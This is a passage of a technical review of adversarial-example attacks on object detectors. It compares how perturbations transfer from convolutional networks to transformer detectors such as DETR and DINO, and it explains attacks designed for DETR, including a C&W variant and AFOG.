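| DETR | ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 86.9 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4* |
| YOLOX | CSPNet | 87.5 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 |
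| DINO | Swin-L | 89.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 |

The benchmark covers only some of the attacks listed in the previous section. It includes no vanishing attack, because no recent one had public code, and it leaves out TOG because it transferred poorly between two copies of YOLOv3. It also omits DAG, RAP, UEA and Daedalus.

### DETR falls about as far as the convolutional detectors

Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based architectures. Their results for DINO-Swin-L support this, since it still scored about 65, 76 and 54 mAP after the three OSFD attacks, while no other detector scored above about 26 under any of them. But DETR-R50 scored only about 8, 5 and 8 mAP on the same images, which contradicts their conclusion. OSFD images made on YOLOv3 hurt DETR almost as much as they hurt YOLOv3 itself.

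DETR also fails in much the same way as Faster R-CNN. Under OSFD from YOLOv3, the score for finding objects regardless of class fell by 93.9 percent on DETR and 95.2 percent on Faster R-CNN, and the share of objects both found and correctly labelled fell by 66.7 and 66.0 percent. (The same breakdown is unusable for Mask R-CNN, because its row is an exact copy of the FCOS row, clean scores included.)

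The fairest test of DETR's encoder-decoder in this benchmark is a comparison with FCOS. Both detectors have a ResNet-50 backbone, their clean scores are 1.4 points apart, and neither served as a surrogate for any attack. Under OSFD, DETR lost about three percentage points less than FCOS with two of the surrogates and one point more with the third. But OSFD nearly destroys both detectors' performance, which could hide a moderate difference in robustness. CAA and EBAD are weaker, so a difference is easier to see, and FCOS was more robust to both. DETR lost 54.7 percent under CAA and 53.9 percent under EBAD, while FCOS lost 41.2 and 39.0 percent. Under a milder version of CAA, DETR lost 23.9 percent and FCOS lost 17.7 percent.

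These figures give little evidence that DETR's encoder-decoder protects it against the attacks. They don't prove that an encoder-decoder makes a detector more vulnerable either, because DETR and FCOS also differ in their losses and training schedules.

OSFD transfers much better than the other two attacks even though its perturbations are smaller. It changed colour values by at most 7 levels, compared with 30 for EBAD and an average maximum of 56 for CAA. It also scored lower on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to people, with 0.20 for OSFD from YOLOv3, 0.31 for CAA and 0.40 for EBAD.

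### Convolutional detectors can resist too

YOLOX, which is fully convolutional, lost far less mAP under CAA and EBAD than DETR did, and somewhat less than Mask R-CNN with its transformer backbone. A detector therefore doesn't need a transformer to withstand these two attacks. Having a transformer also didn't protect DETR or Mask R-CNN from OSFD, which cut the mAP of both by more than three quarters whichever surrogate it used.

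Winter and colleagues suggest that YOLOX and DINO look robust partly because they never served as surrogates. This can't be the main reason for the differences under CAA and EBAD, because FCOS and DETR didn't serve as surrogates either, and they lost between 39 and 55 percent.

Clean accuracy predicts resistance to CAA and EBAD better than architecture does. Among the five detectors that were not surrogates for these attacks, the three with clean scores above 86 lost less than 18 percent, and the two with scores near 80 lost at least 39 percent. Five detectors are too few to establish a rule, and clean accuracy depends on architecture, size and training. Clean accuracy also fails to predict the results for OSFD, where YOLOX dropped by between 70 and 84 percent despite having the second-highest clean score.

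### An earlier test with a noise control

*A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had already tested EBAD on a larger set of detectors, with a budget of 10 levels and all 5,000 images of COCO's validation set. One set of perturbations used Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as surrogates, and another added SSD and FCOS. For both sets, EBAD queried RetinaNet, a one-stage convolutional detector, for its loss.

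Nguyen and colleagues also measured the effect of random noise with the same budget, a control that Winter and colleagues did not report. The next table shows the relative drop (%) in mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.50 for some detectors that were neither surrogates nor the queried model.

| Detector | Backbone | Random noise | EBAD, two surrogates | EBAD, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libra R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 5.2 | 19.8 | 27.6 |
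| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 5.3 | 15.1 | 23.3 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 5.5 | 16.6 | 25.5 |
| RTMDet-L | convolutional | 3.8 | 7.4 | 9.9 |
| GLIP | Swin-T | 3.3 | 7.1 | 10.5 |
| GLIP | Swin-L | 1.9 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| Grounding DINO | Swin-T | 2.9 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Grounding DINO | Swin-B | 2.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 |

DETR's results are again similar to those of convolutional detectors with ResNet backbones. It lost less than Libra R-CNN, a variant of Faster R-CNN, but slightly more than Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101. It also lost more than FCOS with ResNet-50, which lost 11.8 percent in the two-surrogate test. RTMDet, a more recent convolutional detector, was about as resistant as GLIP with a Swin-T backbone. The results in this table split between older and newer detectors, and both groups include convolutional detectors.

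GLIP and Grounding DINO both accept text descriptions of the objects to find. Grounding DINO has a DETR-style encoder-decoder, taken from the DINO detector, and GLIP does not. With the same Swin-T backbone, Grounding DINO lost 1.3 percentage points less than GLIP in both tests, so any benefit from the encoder-decoder was small in this pair. Moving from ResNet detectors to these newer models reduced the loss by far more, but the newer models also differ in backbone, training data and many other ways.

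Much of the newer detectors' advantage comes from larger objects. With four surrogates, Grounding DINO with Swin-B lost 3.5 percent of its score on large objects and 14.2 percent on small ones, while DETR lost 26.9 and 33.2 percent. Like Grounding DINO, the convolutional RTMDet-L lost much more on small objects (23.3 percent) than on large ones (8.3 percent). An average over all sizes can therefore make a detector look safer than it is for small objects, such as distant pedestrians or road signs.

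EBAD was a weak attack in these tests, which limits what we can conclude from the ranking. Random noise produced more than half of the 4.1 percent loss on Grounding DINO with Swin-B. In a smaller test on 500 images with one surrogate at a time, DETR's loss stayed between 7.2 and 8.8 percent whether the surrogate had a ResNet-50, a YOLOv3 backbone or a Swin-T. It was 8.0 percent even when DETR was its own surrogate. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that sharing a backbone doesn't guarantee strong transfer. That is correct for EBAD, but an attack that barely works on DETR with full access is poorly suited to detecting the effect of a shared backbone.

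### Older figures for DETR and Swin

A set of older results is often easier to find than these benchmarks, because Yahn and colleagues gathered it into one table and Jayasundara and colleagues copied most of it. The table lists eleven earlier attacks with the mAP they left on DETR-R50, on a Swin detector, or on both. The rows that bear on attacks from convolutional detectors are these:

| Attack | Budget in levels | Steps | mAP left, DETR-R50 | mAP left, Swin detector |
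|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAG | 16 | 50 | 28.6 | 50.7 |
| RAP | 16 | 50 | 24.7 | 49.5 |
| UEA | 16 | 50 | 28.5 | 50.7 |
| RAD | 16 | 10 | 27.2 | 47.2 |
| GHFD | 16 | 50 | 12.7 | 42.3 |
| EBAD | 10 | 10 | 34.9 | – |

Yahn and colleagues took the first five rows from a 2024 paper by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, which introduced the gradient-guided hierarchical feature attack (GHFD). According to Yahn and colleagues, attacks such as RAD, GHFD and UEA generate their perturbations on a Faster R-CNN surrogate. According to the table's notes, other figures come from the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, which used a budget of 10 levels, the same as in the EBAD row.

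The EBAD figure of 34.9 does not match the survey's result. The survey reports a loss of 8.0 percent with DETR as both surrogate and victim, which would reduce Yahn and colleagues' clean score of 42.1 to 38.7. The EBAD figure probably comes from a different clean score or a different experiment.

Taken at face value, these results show that all four attacks weaken DETR considerably. From a clean score of 42.1, DAG and UEA lowered its mAP by about a third, RAP by about 40 percent and GHFD by about 70 percent, to 12.7. RAP did more damage than DAG or UEA, even though it mainly targets a region proposal network, which DETR lacks. GHFD attacks features, and its larger effect is consistent with the strong transfer of OSFD. Jayasundara and colleagues write that such surrogate attacks leave DETR-R50 "largely intact", but that description hardly fits the GHFD result.

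But the figures don't show how robust DETR is compared with convolutional detectors. The first five attacks used a budget of 16 levels, twice the common 8, and the number of steps ranged from 10 to 50. In Chow and colleagues' tests, DAG changed pixels by only about 6 levels and barely affected an unseen SSD300, so its greater damage to DETR at 16 levels may simply reflect the larger budget. The table also has no results for an unseen convolutional detector attacked with the same images, so DETR's losses have no baseline.

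In the table, an attack called GARSDC reduces DETR to 6.0 mAP, but this result is not clear evidence of transfer. The table labels GARSDC a surrogate attack, while Yahn and colleagues' text groups it with attacks on the victim model. It also used more than 3,000 steps.

The Swin column has a different problem, because Swin is a backbone and the table does not identify the detector that used it in the older experiments. Yahn and colleagues' own result in that column is for a DINO detector with Swin-L, and Jayasundara and colleagues relabel the whole column "DINO". The choice of detector could matter a lot. In Winter and colleagues' results, the same OSFD images from Faster R-CNN cut the mAP of Mask R-CNN with Swin-T by 77.6 percent and that of DINO with Swin-L by 15.4 percent. If the older experiments used a detector such as Mask R-CNN, their figures are weak evidence of how well the attacks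 transfer to DINO.

### Why DINO-Swin-L stands apart

In Winter and colleagues' benchmark, only DINO-Swin-L kept most of its accuracy under OSFD. It differs from DETR-R50 in its encoder-decoder, backbone, size and training.

The encoder-decoder is a possible cause. DINO uses deformable attention and DETR uses dense attention, so DINO's design could offer some protection even though DETR is vulnerable. But two other results suggest that any such protection is limited. The difference between GLIP and Grounding DINO is small, and Jayasundara and colleagues found that perturbations made on DETR-R50 reduced the mAP of DINO-R50, which has DINO's encoder-decoder on a ResNet-50 backbone, by about three quarters. DINO's encoder-decoder did not stop the perturbation in that test, although the attack was not one of those designed for convolutional detectors and the surrogate had the same type of backbone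 as the victim.

A Swin backbone is not sufficient protection either. Mask R-CNN with Swin-T lost 85.5 percent of its mAP to OSFD images made on YOLOv3. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) reports an attack computed on YOLOv8x, another convolutional detector, with success rates of 80.4 percent on Faster R-CNN and 73.6 percent on a detector with a Swin transformer. DAG reached 16.2 percent on the same task. These success rates can't be compared directly with the drops in mAP.

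The type of backbone still seems to matter for DINO. OSFD images from Mask R-CNN with Swin-T reduced DINO's mAP by 40.2 percent, while those from YOLOv3 reduced it by 27.3 percent and those from Faster R-CNN by 15.4 percent. On YOLOX, the Mask R-CNN images did less damage than the YOLOv3 images, so they were not stronger overall. They most likely worked better on DINO because Swin-T and Swin-L share some vulnerable features. DINO still kept about 60 percent of its clean mAP, so any overlap is partial.

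The effects of size and training are harder to isolate. Yahn and colleagues list 217 million parameters for DINO with Swin-L and 40 million for DETR-R50. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, GLIP was more resistant with Swin-L than with Swin-T, but the largest RTMDet (RTMDet-X) was hardly more resistant than the medium one. Training alone can have a large effect. When Winter and colleagues fine-tuned YOLOv3 on clean VOC images, its mAP under a mild version of EBAD rose from 22.0 to 48.7 with no change to the architecture.

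A comparison that separated these causes would combine each encoder-decoder or convolutional design with each backbone, and train all the combinations on the same data:

| | ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional detector | Faster R-CNN: tested, falls | Missing |
| DINO encoder-decoder | Missing | DINO: tested, mostly withstands OSFD |

Winter and colleagues tested two of the four combinations under OSFD. If DINO-R50 also lost about 90 percent, the encoder-decoder would be ruled out as what protects DINO-Swin-L, and the backbone and its pre-training would be the most likely explanations. If it lost only about 30 percent, the explanation would lie in DINO's encoder-decoder or its training method. Testing Mask R-CNN with Swin-L would show whether that backbone protects a detector without DINO's encoder-decoder, and testing DINO with Swin-T would separate the effect of the backbone's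 size from that of its type. Each detector would need to be tested against perturbations from both a ResNet surrogate and a Swin surrogate, since using only one would favour detectors with the other kind of backbone.

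## Why convolutional and transformer networks respond differently to the same perturbation

Most explanations of why the two kinds of network respond differently come from studies of image classifiers, which give a whole image a single label. Researchers have tested many more pairs of classifiers than pairs of detectors, and they can train both kinds of classifier with the same recipe.

The standard transformer classifier is the Vision Transformer (ViT). It cuts a 224 by 224 image into 196 tiles of 16 by 16 pixels, and a linear layer turns each tile into a token. The literature calls the tiles "patches" and their conversion into tokens "patch embedding". Every later layer applies dense attention to all the tokens. In ViT-B/16, B stands for "base" size and 16 is the tile width in pixels. DeiT is a ViT trained with a different recipe. Swin, the backbone of DINO-Swin-L, starts from tiles of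 4 by 4 pixels and limits attention to local windows.

### Transfer between classifiers

*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) first reported that perturbations transfer poorly between convolutional and transformer networks. On ImageNet, with a budget of about 16 pixel levels, perturbations made on ResNet-50 fooled the deeper ResNet-152 on 86.7 percent of images but ViT-B/16 on only 23.8 percent. However, white-box PGD attacks reduced the accuracy of every ViT tested to zero.

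Perturbations can also transfer poorly between convolutional networks. Mahmood and colleagues tested BiT models, which are ResNets pre-trained on a larger dataset. Perturbations made on a 50-layer BiT fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 on 24.7 percent of images, about as rarely as ResNet-50's perturbations fooled the ViT. Perturbations made on ResNet-50 fooled the BiT more often, on 55.3 percent of images.

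Perturbations usually transfer better from a ViT to a convolutional network than the other way round. In the same tests, perturbations made on ViT-B/16 fooled ResNet-50 on 44.0 percent of images, and *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports the same pattern with ViT-B/16 and the convolutional Inception-v3. But Mahmood and colleagues found the reverse on CIFAR-100, a dataset of very small images, where perturbations made on ViT-B/16 fooled a ResNet-56 on 9.0 percent of images and those made on the ResNet-56 fooled ViT-B/16 on 22.2 percent.

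*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests a large collection of transfer attacks under the same settings. The next table gives success rates in percent for perturbations made on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16 levels. The first three victim models are convolutional and the other four are transformers.

| Attack | What it does | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
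|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One step | 54.6 | 48.2 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 14.1 | 18.7 | 19.4 |
| I-FGSM | Ten small steps | 36.5 | 33.6 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 11.7 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
| MI-FGSM | Adds momentum | 57.9 | 53.4 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 22.5 | 26.2 | 28.1 |
| TIM | Also blurs the gradient | 57.9 | 46.9 | 38.9 | 15.3 | 16.5 | 23.2 | 19.0 |
| DIM | Momentum, random resizing and padding | 71.0 | 66.2 | 57.1 | 27.5 | 39.7 | 49.5 | 45.3 |
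| OPS | Random image transformations and perturbations | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 96.3 |

Every transformer is harder to fool than every convolutional network when the attack is MI-FGSM, a common baseline. The difference almost disappears under OPS, the strongest attack in the benchmark, with the same surrogate and budget. The low figures from 2021 therefore reflect weak attacks as well as differences between the networks. However, OPS's success rates are so close to 100 percent that any remaining difference in robustness would be hard to see, and the budget of 16 levels is twice the usual one.

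Some attacks made for ViT surrogates show no clear difference in success rate between convolutional networks and other transformers. One, TGR, fooled four convolutional networks on 58 to 80 percent of images and three other transformers on 61 to 75 percent.

### Local filters and global mixing

A convolutional filter covers a small neighbourhood, so the effect of a changed pixel spreads gradually from layer to layer. In a ViT, a changed tile can affect every token in the first attention layer. If this difference matters, a ViT should be more vulnerable than a convolutional network to a strong change in one small place, and less sensitive to a perturbation that disturbs many local details at once.

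In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) tested the first of these predictions. They trained ResNet-50 with the same recipe as DeiT-small, a model of similar size, and computed an adversarial patch separately for each network. A patch covering a single tile, about 0.5 percent of the image, fooled DeiT-small on 61.5 percent of images and ResNet-50 on 30.6 percent. On a smaller DeiT, the patch worked about equally well anywhere in the image, while on ResNet-18 it worked best near the centre.

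Natural corruptions such as blur had the opposite effect to adversarial patches, harming ResNet-50 more than DeiT-small. With 96 of the 196 tiles corrupted, DeiT-small failed on 7.4 percent of images and ResNet-50 on 18.2 percent. Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention, which lets the model give damaged tiles little weight but also lets an attacker shift weight to a chosen tile. The pixel with the largest gradient lay inside the adversarial patch on 8.3 percent of images for DeiT-small and 0.17 percent for ResNet-50.

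The evidence for the second prediction is weaker. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found that perturbations made on convolutional networks transferred much less well to ViTs than the reverse. The paper suggests that perturbations made on convolutional networks mostly affect local features, to which ViTs are less sensitive. This could explain the result but does not separately test it.

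MLP-Mixer helps narrow down the cause because it cuts the image into tiles and mixes them globally, as a ViT does, but with fully connected layers instead of attention. In *Season*, Wang, Gao and Xu (2026) used MI-FGSM to compute perturbations on ResNet-50. These fooled five convolutional networks on 68 to 90 percent of images, ViT-B/16 on 29.3 percent, Swin-T on 45.7 percent and MLP-Mixer on 37.2 percent. Since MLP-Mixer resists the perturbations about as well as the transformers do, attention is probably not the cause of this resistance, but the tiles or the global mixing could be.

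Ordinary attacks also do little to attention. The output of an attention layer can change because the values change or because the attention weights do, and the gradient has one term for each. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, measured both terms on a natural image and found that the term for the weights was typically about 20 times smaller in ViTs and in the inner layers of DETR's encoder. PGD on the usual loss therefore works almost as if the weights were fixed. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) found that removing the attention term altogether can help attacks transfer to other models.

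### Image tiles

A ViT's tiles have hard borders, and a perturbation computed on one ViT can adapt to them. If it does, it should transfer best to transformers with the same tiles. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) supports this, since tile size affected transfer between transformers more than model size did. In Mahmood and colleagues' tests on small CIFAR-10 images, perturbations made on ViT-B/16 fooled the larger ViT-L/16 on 88.9 percent of images but fooled ViT-B/32, whose tiles are twice as wide, on 57.1 percent. Perturbations made on ViT-B/32 fooled ViT-B/16 on 84.1 percent, possibly because every border in the coarse grid is also a border in the fine one.

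The effect of an adversarial patch also depends on its alignment with the tile grid, but an attacker can compensate for misalignment. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) reports that Gu and colleagues found that shifting a finished patch by one pixel could sharply reduce its success. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) tested patches centred where four tiles meet. These patches raised DeiT-small's loss much less than grid-aligned patches did, but both kinds reduced its accuracy to zero.

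Nothing makes a perturbation computed on a convolutional network align with a ViT's patch grid, so it could be less effective against a ViT. These experiments don't measure how much less, because they compare transformers with one another or use adversarial patches computed for the model under attack.

### Spatial frequency

Any perturbation is a sum of patterns of different spatial frequencies, from low frequencies that change gradually across the image to high frequencies that vary from pixel to pixel. A common hypothesis is that convolutional networks depend more on fine texture and ViTs more on overall shape. If so, perturbations made to fool a convolutional network would be mostly high-frequency and would have little effect on a ViT.

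*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) computed PGD perturbations on each model separately and then kept only some of their frequencies. The next table gives the remaining accuracy, in percent, with a budget of 0.01 (about 2.6 levels).

| Classifier | Clean | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only | All frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (32x4d variant) | 77.6 | 59.0 | 3.3 | 0.4 |
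| ConvNeXt-S (a newer convolutional network) | 82.7 | 76.4 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 73.8 | 60.0 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 55.8 | 33.4 | 0.9 |
| ViT-B/16 behind a ResNet-50 | 84.0 | 79.0 | 7.3 | 0.1 |

The columns are not directly comparable because the low-pass filter keeps only about 2 percent of the frequency components and the high-pass filter about 73 percent, so it is safer to compare models within a column. High frequencies alone eliminated nearly all of the convolutional networks' accuracy, while ViT-B/16 kept almost half of its accuracy. Shao and colleagues suggest that high-frequency patterns are also more specific to individual models, which would explain why perturbations made on ViTs transfer better.

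More recent work also finds that transformers are relatively more sensitive to low-frequency perturbations than convolutional networks are. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, passed attacked images through a low-pass filter and gradually raised its cutoff. With only low frequencies, convolutional networks were about as accurate on attacked images as on clean ones, while ViT-B, Swin-B and DeiT-B were 10 to 20 points less accurate on the attacked images. The experiments used small images, so the frequency bands may not match those of a detector's input. On ImageNet, Wang, Gao and Xu measured 1.75 times as much high-frequency as low-frequency energy in ResNet-50's gradient, and 0.88 times as much in ViT-B/16's.

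Correcting this mismatch closes only a small part of the transfer gap, which suggests that it isn't the main reason for poor transfer. Wang, Gao and Xu split ResNet-50's gradient into two frequency bands and normalised each so that the high frequencies no longer dominated. The attack's success rate on ViT-B/16 rose from 29.9 to 33.9 percent, while its success rate on ResNet-101 stayed near 90 percent. Their complete method, which makes two further changes, reached 35.1 percent on the ViT.

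TIM provides a second check because it blurs the gradient, which removes high frequencies. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, it barely improved transfer to ViT (15.3 percent, against 14.5 for MI-FGSM) and reduced transfer to Swin from 28.1 to 19.0 percent. Random resizing and padding, which don't target any frequency band, nearly doubled the success rate on ViT.

MLP-Mixer doesn't fit the hypothesis either. It is almost as sensitive to high frequencies as ResNet-50, so perturbations computed on ResNet-50 should fool it about as often as they fool a convolutional network, but they fool it much less often. Frequency clearly affects how a network responds to a perturbation computed on it, but seems to explain only a small part of the transfer gap.

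### Gradient alignment

A more general account compares the gradients of the two models directly. Let g_s and g_v be the gradients of the surrogate's and the victim's loss for the same image. If the attacker moves the image a short distance r along g_s, the victim's loss rises by approximately

r · ‖g_v‖ · cos(g_s, g_v),

where the cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) found, on images of handwritten digits, that a higher cosine went with more similar perturbations. The size of the victim's own gradient matters too, as the formula shows.

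For large networks, the cosine between two models' gradients can be tiny. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) reported a cosine of 0.026 between ViT-B/16 and the much smaller ViT-T/16, although the two gave the same prediction on 78.9 percent of images. A short step along one model's gradient would therefore raise the other's loss only 2.6 percent as much as an equal step along the other's own gradient. A cosine of 0.026 is still about ten times that expected between random directions in a 224 by 224 pixel image. Such an image has about 150,000 colour values, and an attack can combine small gains from all of them.

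Gradients also become less aligned during an attack. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) measured the cosine similarity between them at each step of I-FGSM and found that it tended to fall after the first few steps. Extra steps should therefore strengthen the attack on the surrogate but weaken its transfer to other networks. The 2026 benchmark found this pattern with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Going from one step to ten raised success on ResNet-50 from 49.2 to 99.6 percent but lowered it on all seven other networks.

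Attackers can improve the alignment by changing the surrogate. Fine-tuning ViT-B/16 to match the predictions of ViT-T/16 raised the cosine from 0.026 to 0.063. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Spatial Adversarial Alignment* (2025) reports better transfer between the families when a ViT surrogate is trained to match a convolutional network. Perturbations made on surrogates trained to resist attacks also transfer better in both directions, according to *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

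Measuring gradient alignment doesn't explain why two gradients differ. But alignment fits the BiT result better than locality or tiles do, because two ResNets trained differently can have poorly aligned gradients despite their similar design.

### Realistic patches against vision transformers

Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, took an attack designed to hide people from convolutional detectors and applied it to four ViT-B/16 classifiers that decide whether an image shows a person. The attack produces a printable patch and adds creases during optimisation, to imitate folds in clothing. The share of images with people that the classifiers then labelled "non-person" varied widely:

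| Pre-training of the classifier | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Google ViT, ImageNet-21k version | 40.04 |
| DINOv3 | 65.17 |
| Google ViT, standard version | 66.40 |
| DINO (the self-supervised method, not the detector) | 99.97 |

The transfer from convolutional networks to ViTs that Cools and colleagues describe is of the attack method, not of a finished patch, because they optimised a separate patch for each ViT using that ViT's own output. They came closest to testing patch transfer in a single example, in which a patch made for one Google ViT lowered the other Google ViT's confidence in "person" from 99.35 to 30.28 percent.

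The patches were also large, covering 30 to 60 percent of the image during evaluation, so some of the errors may simply come from covering the person. Cools and colleagues left a comparison with random patches to future work. They attribute the spread mainly to pre-training, but the number of optimisation steps also varied, from 3,024 to 5,328. Shao and colleagues had found that pre-training on larger sets of clean images did not make classifiers more robust to small perturbations.

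### Which of these causes apply to detectors

In DETR-R50, a perturbation passes through the convolutional layers of a ResNet-50 before it reaches the attention layers. Each token summarises a region that overlaps with its neighbours' regions, rather than a separate tile. The closest match among the classifiers is the ViT that takes its input from a ResNet-50, which kept 7.3 percent accuracy under high-frequency perturbations, compared with 33.4 percent for the plain ViT. This agrees with the detector benchmarks, where DETR-R50 lost about as much accuracy as convolutional detectors with ResNet backbones.

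However, a convolutional first stage doesn't guarantee good transfer. Mahmood and colleagues tested a similar hybrid on CIFAR-10, and perturbations from four convolutional networks fooled it on only 4.7 to 9.7 percent of images. (They describe the attention layers as coming first, but in the standard hybrid the ResNet does.) Those four networks differed from the hybrid's ResNet in training or depth. DETR-R50 and the convolutional detectors in the benchmarks have more in common, since many of them use a ResNet-50 pretrained on image classification.

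The proposed causes apply more directly to detectors with transformer backbones, such as DINO-Swin-L. But Swin resembles a convolutional network more than ViT does. Perturbations from ResNet-50 fooled Swin more often than they fooled ViT in both 2026 comparisons, and Swin's local windows limit how far information travels in one layer. Shao and colleagues measured accuracies of 7.9 percent for Swin-S, 13.2 percent for ResNet-50 and 39.8 percent for ViT-B/16 under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with a budget of 0.001. Results for plain ViTs therefore probably overstate the protection that a Swin backbone gives a detector.

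The sizes of the effects don't carry over to detectors either. Most of the transfer figures above use 16 levels and count a single changed label, whereas a detector outputs many boxes and its backbone has been trained further on detection. RF-DETR would allow a more direct test than DINO-Swin-L because its DINOv2 backbone is a ViT.

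## Attacks on the detection output of transformer detectors

An attacker with full access to a transformer detector can compute a perturbation from the gradients of the detector's own loss, so the perturbation doesn't need to transfer from another model. This doesn't require any of the components that DETR lacks.

### Standard gradient attacks on DETR

Nazeri and colleagues (2024 preprint, 2026 journal article) ran FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack on four versions of DETR, two with a ResNet-50 backbone and two with a ResNet-101. The versions marked DC5 remove a stride from the backbone's last stage, which doubles the height and width of the feature map and gives the encoder four times as many tokens.

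All three attacks target only the class labels, not the boxes. The next table gives the mAP on COCO's 5,000 validation images after each attack. The last column shows an attack that Nazeri and colleagues designed for DETR.

| Detector | Clean | FGSM, about 13 levels | FGSM, about 26 levels | PGD, 10 levels | C&W, c = 5 | DETR-specific attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 42.0 | 29.3 | 18.8 | 7.0 | 8.7 | 8.4 |
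| DETR-R50-DC5 | 43.3 | 30.9 | 20.3 | 7.3 | 8.1 | 4.7 |
| DETR-R101 | 43.5 | 30.0 | 19.5 | 6.0 | 8.8 | 6.3 |
| DETR-R101-DC5 | 44.9 | 32.2 | 20.5 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 3.4 |

PGD did far more damage to DETR-R50 than FGSM, even with a smaller perturbation budget. Ten steps of PGD cut the model's mAP by 83 percent. Under FGSM, which moved every colour value by about 13 levels, the model kept more than two thirds of its score. A test with FGSM alone would therefore make DETR look fairly robust.

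The PGD figures in the table use an unusually large step size of 0.1, or about 26 levels, while the allowed range is 20 levels wide. Each step therefore moves every value with a nonzero gradient to one edge of its range. With a step of about 8 levels, PGD reduced DETR-R50 to 9.5 mAP, so the attack works with either step size.

Nazeri and colleagues conclude that DETR's attention mechanism doesn't protect it sufficiently, and the scores support that. They also say that using the original DETR lets them isolate the weaknesses of the encoder-decoder, but their experiments can't do this because every perturbation passes through the ResNet first, and the damage could begin there.

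### Adding the loss of every decoder layer

For one object, the C&W attack minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′), with f(x′) = max( Z_correct − max Z_other, −κ ),

where x is the original image, x′ the perturbed one, and Z the raw class scores. (The paper prints the version of f for a targeted attack, in which the two scores swap places.) Suppose the score for "dog" is 6 and the next highest is 2. Then f is 4, and the attack lowers it by bringing the two scores together. With κ = 0, f stays at zero once another class overtakes "dog", and the attack then only tries to shrink the perturbation. A larger c favours damage over invisibility. Raising c from 1 to 5 lowered DETR-R50's remaining mAP from 13.5 to 8.7.

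The DETR-specific attack extends this to the boxes and the intermediate decoder layers. DETR can predict boxes and labels from the object queries after each of its six decoder layers. Training computes a loss for each set of predictions, and an attacker can compute the same losses.

The attack begins with one small step that raises the classification loss, summed over the decoder layers. Call the resulting image x₁. With consistent signs, the attacker then minimises

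ω₁‖x′ − x₁‖² + ω₂ c f(x′) − ω₃ Σₖ L_box,k(x′) − ω₄ Σₖ L_GIoU,k(x′),

where k runs over the decoder's outputs and the weights ω come from a grid search. L_box,k is the error in the box coordinates after layer k. L_GIoU,k is a loss based on generalised IoU, which keeps growing as two boxes that no longer overlap move further apart. The minus signs mean that the attack makes both errors as large as it can. Only the class term f is limited to the final output.

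The first term measures distance from x₁ instead of the original photograph, so it does not penalize the change made in the first step. Nazeri and colleagues intend that step to do some damage even if the next 200 iterations achieve little.

On COCO, this attack was clearly stronger than PGD on the two DC5 versions but slightly weaker on the two standard ones. It did worse on KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes, for which Nazeri and colleagues retrained all four detectors and tested them on 1,871 images:

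| Detector | Clean | PGD, 10 levels | C&W, c = 5 | DETR-specific attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 37.8 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 7.5 |
| DETR-R50-DC5 | 35.2 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| DETR-R101 | 36.7 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| DETR-R101-DC5 | 38.3 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 6.5 |

PGD and C&W both beat it on every detector. This may be because its weights suit COCO better, but the results don't establish that.

Nazeri and colleagues argue that their perturbations are much less visible than PGD's, but they support this with sample images and give no distortion measurements alongside the scores. They also changed several parts of C&W at once (the first step, the box losses and the use of every decoder layer), so it is unclear how much the intermediate layers contribute.

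### How AFOG works

Yahn and colleagues proposed the Attention-Focused Offensive Gradient (AFOG), a stronger attack on the same kind of target. The "attention" in the name refers to a map that the attacker learns, which holds a multiplier for each pixel of the image. AFOG's loss contains only boxes and class labels, not the attention weights in the detector's encoder or decoder, so the attack also works on detectors that have no attention layers.

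The attack first runs the detector on the clean image and treats every detection with a confidence above 0.5 as correct. It therefore needs no human labels. At step k, the perturbed image is

xₖ = Π( x + Aₖ ⊙ Pₖ ),

where P is the perturbation, A is the attacker's map, ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry, and Π enforces the budget. Every entry of A starts at 1, and P starts at random values within the budget. The loss L is the sum of the box and class errors, relative to the detections on the clean image. The attacker raises it by updating both maps:

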